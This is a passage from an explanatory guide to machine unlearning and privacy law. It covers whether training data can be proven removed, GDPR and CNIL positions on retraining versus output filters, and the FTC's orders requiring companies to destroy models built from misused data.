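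*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) argues that inspecting a model's final parameters cannot prove unlearning. Each training step uses the average effect of a batch, and different batches can have the same average. If Marek's chat would move a parameter by 2 and another chat would move it by 4, the average is 3, the same as for two other chats that would move it by 1 and 5. For standard models, Thudi and colleagues found substitute batches that produced nearly the same updates. A dishonest company could therefore keep its model unchanged and present a plausible training record that omits Marek's chat.

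The company can't use the model's parameters to prove that it removed Marek's data, but if the model outputs his address and nothing else could explain it, the removal has failed. Thudi and colleagues say that to prove success, the company needs evidence that it followed a sound procedure. It could, for example, fix a list of the training files in advance and let an auditor watch or repeat part of the run. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) also says that definitions based on retraining are generally not auditable, and proposes a statistical test of the model's outputs instead.

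### Must the company retrain?

In a 2023 passage quoted by Grasshoff and colleagues, Juliussen, Rui and Johansen argued that full retraining is the only method with a proven guarantee, so a request for it has a legal basis in Article 17 of the GDPR and "should be implemented for full GDPR compliance". SISA weakens that premise a little, since it gives the same guarantee to models built for it, but full retraining is still the only method with a proven guarantee for an ordinary chatbot.

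The CNIL allows companies to weigh the cost of retraining. An earlier version of its guidance, *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects' rights* (2024), said companies should consider retraining whenever it was not disproportionate. The January 2026 version still calls retraining the most effective solution but adds filters on the model's output as an alternative. In one of its two examples, a developer may in principle refuse a public figure's request to be erased from a large language model that is very expensive to retrain. In the other, a company must in principle find a solution when a policyholder discovers that an insurance model reveals how much he received for a claim.

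The CNIL prefers filters that block personal data in general over filters that block a list of people who have objected, because changes in the output could reveal who is on the list. Both kinds leave the data in the model, and Grasshoff and colleagues note that people have found ways around filters. The CNIL also warns that if unlearning improves, a company may later have to grant a request it can now refuse.

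The CNIL's reasoning doesn't fully fit Marek's case. The CNIL treats erasure mainly as a consequence of the right to object, and a company can answer an objection by showing compelling grounds to continue. Marek withdrew consent, and the GDPR has no similar balancing test for withdrawal. A company that relied on consent would need some other argument for refusing to erase the data, such as a general principle of proportionality, and the CNIL doesn't explain how that would work when no legal basis remains.

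Cost is also a weaker excuse for Ana's company than for the developer of a large language model, because the company only fine-tuned an existing model on 200,000 chats, which is far cheaper than training one from scratch. It could collect withdrawals and repeat the fine-tuning on a schedule. The CNIL accepts periodic retraining, and the GDPR gives a company one month to act on a request, or three if requests are complex or numerous. Retraining every three months could fit within the longer limit, with filters in the meantime.

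In *Why erasure requests don't require model retraining* (June 2026), Kota, a product manager at Microsoft, defends prospective exclusion, which she describes as the usual practice. Under this practice, privacy teams delete the person's source data, leave it out of all future training, and keep the existing model. Kota argues that a company can guarantee and audit exclusion today, whereas unlearning is "not yet reliable or verifiable enough to anchor compliance". She limits the argument to cases where the training was lawful, the request comes from one person, and tests show that the model isn't memorizing or leaking data. If any of these conditions fails, she says, the company should reconsider retraining. She acknowledges that no regulator has tested the position in enforcement.

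Her first condition excludes Ana, whose chat the company used against her wishes. Marek meets it, unless his consent was invalid because he could never effectively withdraw it. The third condition is the weakest part of the argument. Kota says that one person's influence is diluted across billions of parameters, but a model can still memorize an unusual record, and the tests meant to detect this are unreliable.

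Whether exclusion works also depends on how the company trains its next model. If the company eventually replaces its model with one fine-tuned from the original base, Marek's withdrawal takes full effect, though later than he wanted. If it keeps fine-tuning the old model, or trains a new one on the old one's answers, his influence can continue indefinitely even though every later training file excludes his data. A company that relies on exclusion should therefore set a date for retiring the current model and check what its replacement learns from.

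### What the company should tell Marek

A notice saying "we no longer use your chats for training" could mean that the company excludes only new chats from training, that it also excludes old chats from future training, or that it retrains the existing model without them. The CNIL recommends telling people whether a request covers the training data or the model, and explaining when deleting data from the training set will not immediately change the model.

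Under Kota's approach, an accurate reply to Marek would say that the company has deleted his chats and will not train on them again, but that the current model learned from them and will stay in use until a stated date.

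## When have regulators ordered derived models destroyed?

In 2019, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal law against unfair and deceptive business practices, began ordering companies to destroy models. A model deletion order, also called algorithmic disgorgement, requires a company to destroy both the misused data and what it built with that data. Christina Lee counted at least ten such FTC cases in *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* (2025). In 2026, however, the agency did not require any deletion when it settled a case about photographs used to train face recognition.

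### Six orders

| Company | Alleged misuse | Models the order covered | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica (2019) | Collected Facebook users' data by deception | "Algorithms or equations" that "originated, in whole or in part," from the data | 10 days |
| Everalbum (2021) | Ran face recognition on users' photos without consent and kept photos from closed accounts | Models developed "in whole or in part" using users' biometric information | 90 days |
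| WW/Kurbo (2022) | Collected children's data without parental consent | Models developed "in whole or in part" using data from children in the Kurbo program | 90 days |
| Edmodo (2023) | Collected pupils' data without valid consent and kept them too long | Models developed "in whole or in part" using children's data collected without a parent's consent or a school's authorization | 90 days |
| Ring (2023) | Unlawfully reviewed customers' home videos | Models that Ring could reasonably identify as developed from reviewing and annotating certain recordings | 90 days, unless technically infeasible |
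| Rite Aid (2023) | Used face recognition in stores without reasonable safeguards | Models derived "in whole or in part" from shoppers' photos and videos | 45 days for the photos and videos |

Under the FTC's *Final Order* against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, the ten-day period began when the order took effect, 60 days after the FTC served it. The company also had to name everyone with whom it had shared the data or anything made from them. But the company had filed for bankruptcy in 2018 and never responded to the complaint, according to the Benton Institute's *FTC Issues Opinion and Order Against Cambridge Analytica*, so the order probably mattered more as a precedent than for anything destroyed under it.

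The FTC alleged that Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever, had switched on face recognition for most users and given them no way to turn it off. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* introduced the term "Affected Work Product" for the models Everalbum had to destroy, and later orders reused the term. Everalbum could keep a user's face embedding if that user gave express consent within 90 days. The order had no such exception for models, so users could not consent to Everalbum keeping a model that combined everyone's photos.

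The next two cases involved the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which generally requires a parent's consent before an online service collects data from a child under 13. Kurbo was a weight-management program that WW, formerly Weight Watchers, marketed for children as young as eight. The Kurbo order, quoted in *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022), required the destruction of models built with data from any child in the program. The Edmodo order, attached to the US Department of Justice's *Joint Motion for Entry of Proposed Stipulated Order* (2023), required the destruction of only those models built with data Edmodo had collected without proper permission.

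Ring, a home camera company owned by Amazon, got the most lenient terms. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Monetary Judgment* (2023) allowed Ring to keep a model if deleting it was "technically infeasible", provided its chief executive identified the model and explained why under oath.

Rite Aid, a drugstore chain, had obtained its face recognition system from another company. According to Lee, the settlement order also required Rite Aid to ask third parties that had received shoppers' photos and videos to delete them and any models derived from them. The FTC announced the settlement in December 2023, and a court entered the order the following February.

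### How much counts as "derived"?

None of these orders sets a minimum share of the training data that must have been misused. The phrase "in whole or in part" covers a model trained on one misused photograph and a million lawful ones. The regulator doesn't have to measure how much the photograph changed the model.

It is less clear whether the orders cover models trained on another model's answers. Cambridge Analytica's order covered anything that "originated" partly from the data, which could well include a distilled model. Everalbum's covered models developed "using" biometric information. A student model trained only on its teacher's answers would fit that wording less easily, even if the teacher was trained entirely on users' faces.

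Ring's order covers models developed from the "review and annotation" of recordings, so it deals directly with training labels. But it applies only to models that Ring had identified or could reasonably identify. A company with poor provenance records might therefore have to destroy fewer models than one that had carefully documented its training data.

### How the FTC checked compliance

The FTC relied mainly on companies' own statements as evidence of deletion. Cambridge Analytica, Everalbum, WW, Edmodo and Ring each had to confirm the deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. Rite Aid's chief executive had to certify compliance every year. Edmodo also had to report how many accounts had given consent, refused it or not replied, but it did not have to say how many models it had destroyed. Ring had to hire an independent assessor for its new privacy program, but the assessor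 did not have to check the deletions.

Everalbum had to produce records within ten days of a request from the FTC and let the agency interview staff who agreed to it. FTC investigators could also pose as customers.

Everalbum's case has the best public record, partly because the World Privacy Forum, a research and advocacy group, asked the FTC to publish the company's compliance report. The FTC agreed, according to the group's *FTC agrees to make compliance report public in face recognition-related case*. In the 2022 report, Everalbum, by then renamed Paravision, includes one sentence on deletion, which says that it submitted the required statements on time. The company also says that it did not train any of the technology it sells on data from the Ever app. It had said before the order was final that the data and algorithms were gone, according to Biometric Update's *FTC to publish compliance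 report on biometric privacy settlement with Paravision*.

The public knows less about the other cases. JD Supra's *No Time to Weight and Watch* points out that nothing indicated which of WW's algorithms the order covered, or whether there were any. An investigator can more easily check that a company has stopped using a model than that the model no longer retains somebody's data. Proving that no copy of the model survives is much harder, but a sworn statement at least exposes whoever signs it to prosecution for lying.

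### OkCupid and Clarifai

On 30 March 2026, the FTC announced a settlement with the dating service OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas. The agency alleged that OkCupid had given an unrelated company access to nearly three million users' photos, along with location and other data, despite promising not to share personal information in this way. OkCupid placed no contractual limits on how the recipient could use the data. The FTC also accused the companies of concealing the transfer and trying to obstruct its investigation.

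The recipient was Clarifai, an AI company that wanted the photos to train face recognition models. Some OkCupid executives had invested in Clarifai. According to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026), Clarifai's founder asked for the photos in 2014, writing that OkCupid "must have a HUGE amount of awesome data for this".

The settlement prohibits OkCupid and Match from misrepresenting how they handle personal data or what their privacy controls do. Hughes and Whitford (2026) report in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* that it requires no payment or deletion. Venable's *FTC OkCupid Settlement* (2026) adds that, unlike many earlier privacy settlements, the settlement does not require the companies to maintain a compliance program.

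Reuters reports that Clarifai certified to the FTC on 7 April that it had deleted the data, although the FTC had not accused it of wrongdoing and the settlement did not require it to delete anything. On 16 April, Clarifai told the office of Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, that it had also destroyed any models built from the photos and that no third party had received the data. It did not answer Reuters' questions about how many models there were or how long it had used them. Trahan welcomed the news but said the FTC "should have never settled for less in the first place". An FTC spokesperson called the matter "a completely baseless issue manufactured by Democrats".

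### The FTC's change of course

On the day of the settlement, FTC Commissioner Mark Meador told a privacy conference that orders to delete data and algorithms "are viewed as the more extreme measures". He said that all options remained available but that a remedy had to solve the problem. Hughes and Whitford note that such orders were common under Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC from 2021 to 2025. They add that a recent $10 million children's privacy settlement with Disney required no deletion either.

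The change fits a wider federal policy. DiResta (2026) explains in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* that the Trump administration, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, told the FTC to review its past orders and seek to change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation". In December 2025, the FTC canceled an order that had barred the company Rytr from offering an AI tool for writing customer reviews. That order did not concern misused training data, but the review covers all of the agency's final orders. Canceling an old deletion order would not bring back a destroyed model, but it could free the company from reporting duties and other restrictions that would otherwise last years.

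Nothing in the OkCupid settlement suggests that the FTC still normally requires companies to destroy models trained on misused data. But the case was unusual, because the data had changed hands more than eleven years earlier and another company held the models. Two settlements without deletion do not prove that the FTC has abandoned the remedy.

### Orders outside the United States

In January 2025, South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission found that the payment service Kakao Pay had passed users' data to Alipay without proper consent, and ordered Alipay to destroy the scoring model it had built with the data. This was stricter than the FTC's response in the OkCupid case, where one company had also disclosed the data and another had built the model. The FTC settled only with the companies on the disclosing side.

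EU data protection authorities can also order a company to erase a model, but there is no well-known case of one doing so. In the United States, state attorneys general and private litigants have started to seek this remedy too, according to Lee.

### The case for destroying models

Deleting only the photos would have let Everalbum keep the face recognition technology it built with them. In *FTC proposes precedent setting face recognition settlement*, the World Privacy Forum argued that letting a company keep such a model is much like letting it keep the gains from its misconduct. Lee connects this argument to two older legal remedies, in which courts make wrongdoers give up their profits or exclude evidence that the police obtained illegally.

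The FTC also has reason to order a model destroyed when it cannot fine the company, because losing the model may be the only serious consequence the company faces. Reuters notes that the FTC had no legal power to fine OkCupid for the violations it alleged. This reason is weaker for children's data, because COPPA allows civil penalties. WW paid $1.5 million. Edmodo agreed to a $6 million penalty, but the payment was suspended on the basis of its sworn financial statements.

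### The case against

Lee concludes that destroying models is often an inappropriate remedy, largely because many companies contribute to an AI system. Suppose a hotel chain has adapted the support model from Ana's broadband company and knows nothing about the ignored refusals. If an order covers the chain's version, an innocent business and its guests lose a working service. If it doesn't, the chain can keep using whatever the model learned from the refusers' chats. Everalbum's order covered the company, its staff and anyone acting together with it who had notice of the order. It probably would not have covered an independent customer like the hotel chain.

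The penalty can also be far out of proportion to the misuse. Under the phrase "in whole or in part," ignoring one refusal among 200,000 chats carries the same penalty as ignoring 40,000. The FTC can avoid absurd results by choosing not to seek deletion, but a company cannot easily predict that choice. An EU authority would have to consider proportionality before ordering a model erased.

Conversely, a company that can build a replacement may lose little. Lee argues that a company that had obeyed the law might still have built a similar model with lawful data. Paravision, which used its customers' photos to enter the face recognition business, still sells face recognition. It says that it now trains on public datasets, images of consenting employees and images from suppliers who must obtain consent. In its compliance report, it describes its technology as among the highest ranked in the world.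 The order may still have delayed the company and cost it money.

Rite Aid's case illustrates a different objection. Lee distinguishes orders that respond to how a company obtained its training data from proposals to destroy models because of the harm they cause in use. The FTC's main complaint concerned use. It alleged that Rite Aid had deployed face recognition without taking reasonable steps to protect shoppers. Lee notes that the models derived from shoppers' images may not even have been the ones that ran the system. The same settlement banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for five years, according to Inside Privacy's *Rite Aid Settles FTC Allegations Regarding Use of Facial Recognition Technology*. That ban addressed the harm much more directly than destroying the models did.

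Lee proposes matching the remedy to the harm, considering its effects on everyone in the supply chain, and giving regulators more options. On that approach, destruction makes most sense when the misused data were central to the model and few outsiders depend on it, as with a company's own face recognition model trained mostly on its users' photos. When the data played a small part, a regulator could require the company to retrain the model without them by a fixed date. Unlearning would be another option if it became reliable enough to check.

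### Why these orders give Ana and Marek no rights

Suppose Ana lived in the United States. Ana's company offered a setting to keep her chats out of training and then ignored it, which the FTC could treat as deception. Only the FTC could decide whether to bring that case, because individuals cannot sue under the FTC Act. Under terms like Everalbum's, the company would have to destroy the whole model, including what the model had learned from customers who agreed to training. Under terms like OkCupid's, the company could keep the model but would have to describe its privacy settings truthfully. Neither outcome would give Ana a right to have her own chat removed.

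Marek would have an even weaker case, because he agreed to the training and his later withdrawal does not make that training deceptive. The FTC might act if the company had promised to remove withdrawn chats from its model and then failed to.

The FTC's 2023 case over Amazon's voice assistant Alexa is a closer match for Marek because it involved a failure to honor deletion requests. According to WilmerHale's *FTC Announces Enforcement Actions Against Amazon’s Alexa and Ring Divisions* (2023), the proposed order required Amazon to delete inactive child accounts and certain voice recordings and location data, and barred it from using such data to train its algorithms. In effect, this was prospective exclusion, the same remedy many companies already offer people who withdraw consent.
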